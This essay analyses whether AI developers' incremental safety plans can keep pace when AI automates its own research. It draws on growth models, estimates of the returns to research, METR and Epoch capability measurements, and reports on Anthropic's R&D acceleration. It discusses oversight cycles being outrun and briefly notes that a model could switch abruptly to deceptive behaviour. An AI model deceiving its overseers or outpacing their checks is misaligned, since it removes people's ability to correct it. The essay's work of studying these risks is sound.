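In the 2025 interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Daniel Filan asked Albanie, who contributed to the plan, how people could keep up. Running an experiment, thinking about the results and building a fix all take a person a certain amount of calendar time, however fast capabilities are rising. Albanie replied that DeepMind would have to carefully measure how good its models were at research, keep estimating how far its safety buffers extended, and reassess the risks at ever shorter intervals. Development would have to stop if some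 part of this process couldn't safely go any faster.

Filan checked his understanding with an example. Suppose the current safeguards will work until research inputs have doubled, and the company has new safeguards ready once inputs have risen 1.3-fold. At steady exponential growth, inputs reach that level about 38% of the way through the doubling time. If inputs double every 90 days, the company has 34 days to develop the new safeguards. If they double every three days, it has about 27 hours.

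Albanie agreed that, at such speeds, AI would have to do much of the safety research, and called this "a fairly foundational component". The written plan says that automating safety research is not its primary aim. Filan contrasted this with *The Checklist*, an essay by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, which makes automating safety work the main goal. Filan did not think the essay was Anthropic's official plan. Albanie said Google DeepMind was pursuing several approaches and would concentrate on automation if progress accelerated. He thought it highly plausible that developers would at some point be unable to make a strong enough case that they could continue safely. But he said that stopping would be a consequence of lacking adequate safeguards, not one of the plan's starting assumptions.

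### The shared argument and its missing premise

The three companies' reasons for learning step by step fit into a single argument:

1. General capability rises without large jumps relative to computation, data and research effort.
2. Developers increase these inputs in modest steps, so each system is only somewhat more capable than the last.
3. Each system has milder versions of the faults that its successor would have.
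4. People can find these faults, fix them and check that the fixes work.
5. Therefore, people can make each system safe before they need to rely on its successor.

The conclusion requires faults to be fixed before the successor arrives, but none of the premises limits how soon it arrives. For example, a hypothetical company has 100 people who double its AI's capability every month, and ten others who take a month to diagnose and repair the faults in each new system. The company then replaces the 100 with AI systems that do 100 times as much research. If each doubling still takes the same amount of research, capability now doubles about every seven hours. Progress is still as smooth relative to research effort, the faults still appear in mild form, and the ten people can still fix each one. But they still need a month for the first repair, and capability doubles a hundred times in that month.

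For the argument to hold, oversight effort must also grow with research effort, fast enough that each fix is ready before capability outgrows the existing safeguards, or developers must hold progress back whenever it doesn't.

Oversight needs more than extra staff or computation. Suppose AI can speed up every part of an oversight cycle except a one-month wait, perhaps for a trial with real users. If the buffer covers a fourfold increase in capability, that month is too long once capability doubles in less than about two weeks. At that point, only slowing development will work, however many AI overseers the company adds.

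The companies know that they need faster safety work or slower capability growth. The LessWrong commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* summarises the options in Pachocki's essay as accelerating alignment work or slowing the growth of capabilities, and his recommendation as doing both. Google DeepMind makes faster safety research a condition of leaving risks for later. Smooth progress doesn't ensure that either will happen, because faster oversight depends on whether AI is able to help with it, and a slowdown depends on how the companies act.

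### Mowshowitz's criticism and the case for the plans

Mowshowitz had already challenged the argument in 2025. In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, he praised Google DeepMind for publishing its assumptions but called its reliance on continuity "scary as all hell". He thought GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been fairly discontinuous jumps, at least from outside the companies, and expected larger ones once AI began improving itself. He also complained that it wasn't clear how large, frequent or general an advance had to be before the assumption failed.

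If a new model seems like a jump to outsiders, that is only weak evidence that progress was discontinuous relative to inputs, because the company may have put far more computation into that model.

Mowshowitz's point about behaviour is harder to answer. A model may change its behaviour abruptly when a new strategy becomes workable, even if its abilities have improved only slightly. An accident could happen suddenly even if the risk of it had risen gradually for years. If so, weaker models may not show milder versions of their successors' faults, and extra time spent studying them might not reveal those faults. Google DeepMind's researchers consider such thresholds the best argument against their assumption, but expect them to matter little because big jumps are rare in other technologies that also have thresholds. That is a reasonable guess about overall capability, but it is less reassuring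 about deception, where Yudkowsky expected a small gain in ability to change behaviour completely.

Mowshowitz also noted that progress can be continuous and expected and "still be remarkably fast", so he thought it would be a major mistake for everyone to give up on longer-term safety research. He accepted that Google DeepMind should mostly plan for continuous progress, but wanted it to prepare for a sudden leap as well. In his view, its existing plan for a leap amounted to pressing an alarm button. He thought the company should decide in advance who may press the button, when they must, and what happens next, because there would be little time and heavy pressure not to press it.

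The best defence of the plans starts from OpenAI's 2025 argument that nobody can predict every alignment problem from theory alone. Learning step by step is worth doing even if it might fail when progress is fast, as long as people keep watching for when it stops working.

Google DeepMind measures progress against inputs rather than calendar time, which also gives developers some control. A company decides how much computation and how many AI researchers to use on its next model. If capability rises smoothly with those inputs, the company can choose an increase small enough for its safeguards to cover, then wait for the next fix before making another. If capability jumps unpredictably, even a very cautious company might exceed what its safeguards can cover. Smooth progress therefore makes it possible to slow down gradually.

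When AI does the research, each better model can do more of it on the same hardware, so research effort keeps growing even without new chips unless someone limits it. To use this control and hold its research effort steady, a company would have to give its AI researchers less work with every improvement they made. It would also have to accept the risk that its rivals would not do the same.

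## How automated research steepens a smooth curve

When AI systems do AI research, each improvement adds to the research effort behind the next one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model. A fixed stock of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers, which together write two papers a month.

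Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before. Suppose each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18). The number of researchers only doubles each time, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

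Eth and Davidson point out that their analysis doesn't depend on a discontinuous jump, because ordinary software improvements are enough to drive the loop. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also calls a runaway loop of this kind plausible.

### The growth equation

Economists have an equation for this contest between research effort and difficulty. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain economic growth, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. It gives the growth rate of a technology as:

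(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology. For AI software, it is roughly the number of equally good AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. If an improvement makes each AI researcher better, it counts as much as the extra copies that would be equally useful. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, I is the research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The two exponents decide the shape of the curve:

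- λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces progress twice as fast. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Every time A doubles, the next doubling needs 2^β times as much research.

Once AI does all the research, the research effort is the amount of computation, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. Replacing I with C × A gives:

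dA/dt = kA^γ, where γ = 1 + λ − β

Here k combines θ and the amount of computation, so it stays constant as long as the developer adds no chips.

Each time A doubles, the AI researchers get 2^λ times as much done per month, but the next doubling needs 2^β times as much research. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) = 2^(1−γ) times as long as the last one. If λ is larger than β, γ is above 1 and each doubling is shorter than the one before. Researchers usually express this condition with the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1, stay the same length if it is 1, and get longer if it is below 1. Some papers, including Ord's, use r for the exponent γ instead.

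According to Eth and Davidson, r is also the number of times software doubles when the total research on it doubles. If r is 1.5, each doubling of research improves software by one and a half doublings, whether the research takes people ten years or AI systems ten days. Progress is a straight line when plotted against total research on logarithmic scales, so Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity can hold even while the curve of progress over time steepens.

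### A worked case

Suppose γ is 1.25 and the first doubling of capability takes six months, about as long as Eth and Davidson think AI software has recently taken to double in efficiency. Each later doubling then takes 2^(−0.25), or about 84%, as long as the one before. The table shows capability through twelve doublings and how much it would grow during an oversight cycle that always lasts three months.

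| Doubling | Begins after | Takes | Growth in a three-month cycle that begins then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 months | 6.0 months | 1.4-fold |
| 2nd | 6 months | 5.0 months | 1.5-fold |
| 3rd | 11 months | 4.2 months | 1.6-fold |
| 4th | 15 months | 3.6 months | 1.8-fold |
| 5th | 19 months | 3.0 months | 2-fold |
| 9th | 28 months | 1.5 months | 4.6-fold |
| 12th | 32 months | 0.9 months | 21-fold |

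At the start, the overseers can finish a cycle in half the time capability takes to double. After about 19 months, a cycle takes as long as a doubling. After about 32 months, with no jump anywhere on the curve, capability doubles in less than a month and grows more than twentyfold before the overseers finish their next cycle.

Enlarging the safety buffer has diminishing returns. With a twofold buffer, overseers can safely begin a cycle at any time in the first 19 months. A fourfold buffer extends this period by more than eight months, to about 27, and an eightfold buffer extends it by less than three more, to about 30.

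The schedule from Chan and colleagues, in which each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, is steeper still and corresponds to a γ of about 1.4. Whether the doubling time shrinks depends only on whether γ is above 1, but small differences in γ greatly change how fast it shrinks. With a γ of 1.05 and the same six-month start, the doubling time would take more than seven years, instead of 19 months, to fall to three months.

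Taken literally, the equation predicts that capability in the worked case would become infinite after about 38 months, which is impossible. It predicts this because the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. On a graph, the curve would approach a vertical line, called an asymptote, without ever crossing it. Writers on AI often use the word "singularity" for the moment this line marks.

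### Generation time

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects capability to become infinite. The model would stop matching reality before then, just as a population that grows exponentially eventually runs out of food or space. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for an asymptote.

One of Ord's examples is a measure of AI that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If this pattern continued, each doubling would take less time than the last, but the measure would still be finite on any date. The equation dA/dt = kA^γ can't produce this kind of growth. If γ is 1 or less, growth is at most exponential, and if γ is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite time. He argues that the lack of anything in between comes from the form of the equation, which economists chose partly for convenience.

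His larger objection is that the equation treats the feedback as continuous, as though each tiny improvement immediately helped produce the next. In practice, an AI system has to design, train or modify its successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time. He compares the loop to the howl of a microphone placed too close to a speaker. The sound has to travel from the speaker to the microphone before it can get louder, so the volume rises in steps. If the two were 30 metres apart, each step would last about a tenth of a second.

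An asymptote, where capability becomes infinite by some date, requires infinitely many generations before that date, so the generation time must approach zero. If a generation never takes less than a week, at most 52 generations fit into a year. Each improves on the last by a finite amount, so capability at the end of the year is finite, however large the improvements are.

Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time only if the generation time shrinks quickly enough. If successive generations take 1 month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on, all of them together take two months. But if they take 1 month, half a month, a third of a month, a quarter of a month and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no asymptote, even though the generation time still approaches zero. When the times do shrink quickly enough, infinitely many generations produce an asymptote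 even if each adds only the same small amount to capability.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early version of this idea in 1985. He imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computing speed took two years, the AI researchers would think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that would take six months, and so on, until they reached infinite speed after four years in total.

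Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could shrink like this. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and designing a better way to train a model might take months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes the model good at research. Improving them repeatedly would soon stop helping unless the model also improved.

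Long training runs are the most obvious obstacle to shorter generations. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to train faster. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could make the next run a third as long and still use the equivalent of ten times as much computation. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. Their argument is a good reason to expect generations to get shorter, but it doesn't show that they can keep shrinking towards zero.

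If there is a minimum time between generations, and each generation improves on the last by the same proportion, growth eventually becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Ord describes a possible sequence in which progress starts at the pace of human researchers, accelerates as AI takes over their work, stays at a steady machine pace for a while, and levels off as the systems approach some limit.

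In the worked case, suppose each generation doubles capability and takes at least a month. From about the 32nd month onwards, capability would double every month. A three-month cycle would then span an eightfold rise, so an eightfold buffer would be enough while growth stayed at that pace. A minimum generation time therefore matters a great deal for oversight, and developers could create one by requiring a round of tests before each new generation.

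But a minimum generation time limits growth per cycle only if the improvements don't get larger. Suppose a developer produces a new generation every three months, and the first is twice as capable as its predecessor, the second four times, the third sixteen times and the fourth 256 times. This growth has no asymptote, but the third generation would still overwhelm overseers with a three-month cycle and a fourfold buffer.

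A one-time speedup could be enough to make progress too fast to oversee. Ord warns that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. A six-month oversight cycle would then have to cover five years of such progress.

It would also be hard to tell in advance which kind of growth was under way. Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on its entire future course, so Ord argues that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm one or rule one out without strong assumptions about the equation's form. For example, the shorter doubling times that METR has measured since 2024 are compatible with either kind of growth. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

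### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r without waiting for AI to take over research. They compare how fast a kind of software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. If the software's efficiency doubled three times while the effort doubled twice, r would be about 1.5.

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program that its developers have improved steadily since 2013. The developers estimate how much each update raises the program's playing strength, and Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work, gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15.

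This estimate is slightly more than one standard error below the threshold. If AI software resembled chess software, progress would most likely slow gradually, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out acceleration.

Most other estimates are higher and less reliable. Eth and Davidson report central estimates of 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and 1.1 for linear programming, a type of optimisation. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. According to Epoch AI, each of these estimates is based on a single figure for the average rate of improvement and uses the number of authors publishing in the field as a proxy for research effort. None is above 1 by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result because it has the best data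 for chess.

The figures for two of the fields also measure the wrong quantity for the growth equation, which depends on how much computation a finished system needs to run. That determines how many AI researchers can run on a fixed stock of chips. The vision figure measures how much computation it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much data it needs.

Erdil and colleagues had another problem with their estimate for the whole US economy, where they put r at about 0.25. Productivity and the number of researchers had risen together so steadily that 67 years of data contained only about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent years would. They could estimate the ratio of the two fairly well, but only by assuming that research effort affected productivity, since the data alone didn't rule out that it had no effect.

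The value of r determines whether doublings get shorter, but how much shorter depends on the difference between λ and β. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the last when λ is 1, and about 97% as long when λ is 0.3. So someone who knew only r would not know how soon progress would become too fast for a three-month oversight cycle.

Eth and Davidson start from the evidence on vision and other software, then adjust their estimate of r upwards because that evidence leaves out the capabilities AI systems gain from better training and from being given better tools and instructions once finished. Their best guess is that r is currently between about 1 and 4.

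All this evidence comes from years in which researchers had more and more computing power, which may have caused much of the improvement in software. AI researchers have to run experiments, and if the supply of chips stopped growing, adding more researchers might eventually achieve very little. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, and thinks software's dependence on hardware could prevent it from accelerating on its own. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that a large AI workforce could choose experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the results were clear. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Davidson and Houlden (2025),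 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add that the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies haven't been able to run more of those over time, because the biggest runs have grown along with the supply of chips. These replies weaken the objection but don't refute it, and Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r to between about 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed.

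Davidson and Houlden show how much judgement goes into such a figure. They begin with 1.4 for computer vision and double it to 2.8 because better training also makes models more capable. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training, then lower it to 3 because there would be no extra computation for experiments. They reduce it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer get the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware, and then to 1.2 because they expect the remaining improvements to be harder to find by 2030. If the final estimate were a fifth lower, r would be below 1 and doublings would get longer instead of shorter. Their full range is 0.4 to 3.6.

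Other work supports this caution. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates of how fast AI software is improving, one of the two quantities needed to calculate r, and finds very wide margins of error. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing estimates rest on weak data and that the underlying model may be wrong. It recommends experiments to test the question directly. The evidence does not yet show whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

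### How much progress might fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden simulated what might happen after a company fully automates its AI research. They assumed the company could replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimated about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would then happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write coherent text, from the first version of ChatGPT.

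If three years of AI progress at the recent rate took place evenly over one year, a three-month oversight cycle would have to cover nine months' worth of progress. If ten years of progress took place in one year, the same cycle would have to cover two and a half years' worth.

These odds depend on r and on how much the new workforce would speed up research at first. The AI systems in the simulation would supply 900 times as much thinking, but research would speed up by much less, because they would duplicate work and compete for the same chips. Using a simple economic model, Davidson and Houlden estimated that software would improve 15 times as fast. Most of the other methods they tried gave answers between 5 and 28, though one of these was a survey of only five researchers. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

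With the median values, most of the steepening comes from this first speed-up. Software's doubling time falls from three months to about eleven days when the AI workforce starts. The simulation also assumes that r declines as the software approaches its ultimate limits, so after about seven more doublings r drops below 1 and progress begins to slow. By then the doubling time has fallen only a little further, to about ten days. The loop's acceleration is much gentler than in the worked case, with a γ of 1.05 at the start.

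The arrival of the workforce makes the curve bend sharply, but capability still doesn't jump. In practice, the bend would be more gradual, because AI would take over research bit by bit. Davidson and Houlden reached the same main conclusion in a version where the speed-up builds over several years, and in another where training runs have to get shorter as progress accelerates.

Progress could outrun oversight even if r were below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and each later one takes 35% longer. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in just under a year. It would improve roughly fivefold during a three-month oversight cycle that began on the first day. The fifth doubling, which would start more than six months in, would be the first to take longer than three months. By then, overseers with a twofold buffer would have been behind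 for half a year.

Davidson and Houlden call their model a rough calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. It leaves out growth in computing power, which would speed up progress. It may also overstate the effect of full automation, because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements. And it assumes that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, make sure they are safe or assess the legal risks, so the odds apply only to a company that never pauses for oversight.

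## What the measured capability curves show

If automated research is speeding up AI progress, measurements of AI capability should eventually show it. The two best-known long-running measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, have both risen faster since 2024. But both are becoming less precise as models improve, and the faster rise could have several causes.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

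Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In a later analysis, with data from September 2026, it placed the change at the first "reasoning" models, which OpenAI released in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released thirteen months later in September 2026, scored 167. That is about 16 points a year, so the index shows little further acceleration since 2024.

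Measured capability made a small jump when the rate changed. The trend line for reasoning models starts almost five points above the line for older models, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that developers also began using more computation to run their models, and more reinforcement learning to train them, at about the same time. Larger inputs may explain part of the jump, in which case that part is compatible with Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity.

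For the same report, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and compared how well each predicted later results. Two separate straight lines, one for each kind of model, did best on the index, on METR's time horizon and on a collection of mathematics tests. But several curves that keep getting steeper also did well on each measure, so the researchers couldn't determine a growth rate. Ord had warned that a limited run of data would leave this kind of doubt.

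A straight line on the index can also correspond to exponential growth on another measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that each five-point rise in the index went with a doubling of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double about every four months and grow sevenfold in a year.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 held the record score for almost a year from March 2023. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models set new records, one about every seven and a half weeks, and the lead passed between companies five times. A six-month oversight cycle would have spanned three or four of these records. The gains were mostly small, averaging about two points, and the largest was six points, from OpenAI's o1-mini to its successor o1.

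The steps are so small that it is often unclear which model is ahead. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, is more than six points wide, which equals more than five months of progress at the current rate. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, only at its maximum setting. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that it tied with its rivals one setting lower.

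The public record also leaves out the models that companies use internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of test tasks, raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In the new results, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected a modelling error, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut equals about a month of progress at the 89-day rate.

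The rise has been fairly smooth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs. By August, he thought progress had sped up somewhat, but without any very large jumps. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. METR's 89-day figure is much shorter, partly because it includes models released after August 2025 and perhaps partly because of the new tasks.

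The doubling time changes little when errors in the human times are taken into account. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

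Equal multiples of the horizon don't always represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and early 2025. Some of the growth in those two years therefore needed little extra ability, but the easier range can't explain the fast doublings since then.

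The bigger problem is that METR has been running out of hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, a twelvefold range. At the 89-day doubling time, the horizon takes almost eleven months to grow twelvefold, so the measurement alone can't show whether Opus 4.6 was far ahead of the trend or far behind it. In its February progress report, METR called even the enlarged task set nearly saturated. In May, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at a minimum of 16 hours on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

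METR released a new version in November, accompanied by a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

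This matters because AI research involves a lot of judgment. Naam compares the benchmark trend with records of real work inside AI companies. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted OpenAI's own figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

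METR's human times explain part of the gap, because people who know a codebase can be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, but a three- or fourfold difference remains. Naam's comparison is good evidence against reading METR's horizon as the length of research project that AI can handle. It is less reassuring about dangerous tasks where success is easy to check.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, first estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it reported that newer models had exceeded even the faster trend. A developer relying on the first estimate would have expected a fourfold safety buffer to last sixteen months, but at the second rate it would last a little over nine.

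### Sudden gains on single tests

Scores on a single test can rise much faster than the averages. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% when it released the puzzles in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September. These figures come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and are meant to be comparable. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory.

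Astra scored about two points above the trend line on the Epoch index, well within the range Epoch AI had predicted. An overseer who watched only that index would have seen an ordinary new model, but on ARC-AGI-3 a skill went from almost absent to fairly reliable in under six months.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. This may be because companies haven't focused their recent training on this kind of task, but there was also only about a year of earlier results to compare.

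Researchers have argued about sudden gains since at least 2022. That year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues, called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. In one example, language models scored close to zero on arithmetic until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

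Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from strict scoring rules, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also produced apparent leaps in image models by choosing a strict enough rule.

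Their reply showed that a score can rise sharply without a sharp change in the model. But it didn't give developers a way to predict when a particular score would start to climb. To do that, they would have to find a measure that improved gradually and work out what value of it a model needed to succeed.

Perplexity, one such gradual measure, is how uncertain a model is about each next piece of text, so a lower value is better. OpenAI published its own record of perplexity in November 2026 and proposed using it to monitor the pace of progress, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Perplexity could reveal a change in pace that saturated tests would miss, but developers can't tell from a lower value which dangerous task their next model will be able to complete.

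### Whether automated research is the cause

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure suggests that automation is spreading quickly, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work is going. If the models did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research and development would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A larger speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the rest.

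In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the document was less definite. It gave a central estimate of a speed-up just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also treated a speed-up above two as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

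METR then made its own estimate of the acceleration after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

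The main public evidence for this is METR's estimate, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier Anthropic document gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

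One reason for the lower figure may be that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. On the Epoch index, its best model was about five points below the frontier trend in September 2025 and half a point above it by June 2026. Anthropic gained almost 16 points in that time, while the trend rose by about ten. Catching up can't account for any gains from Anthropic's unreleased models since June. METR gives other possible explanations, including that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

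A similar disagreement followed the release of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, wrote that the model showed about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index but was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's. A reader replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic scores, which someone had converted to Epoch AI's scale to compare them with other companies' models. Todd thought the most likely explanations for the jump were chance, catching up, or an unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating on a bigger scale. He doubted that AI had made the company's researchers productive enough to explain the jump.

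METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, though it calls this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't responsible. But Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Both findings can be true, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

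Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, where those using its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, and in May it had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Even accurate answers would only measure individual productivity, and those gains shrink when workers have to wait for experiments or compete for chips. Todd cites Greenblatt's estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive by the spring, and calculates that overall progress would then have been about 1.2 times as fast. By Anthropic's own estimate, even a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress.

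Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment for one of the most important measurements in the field.

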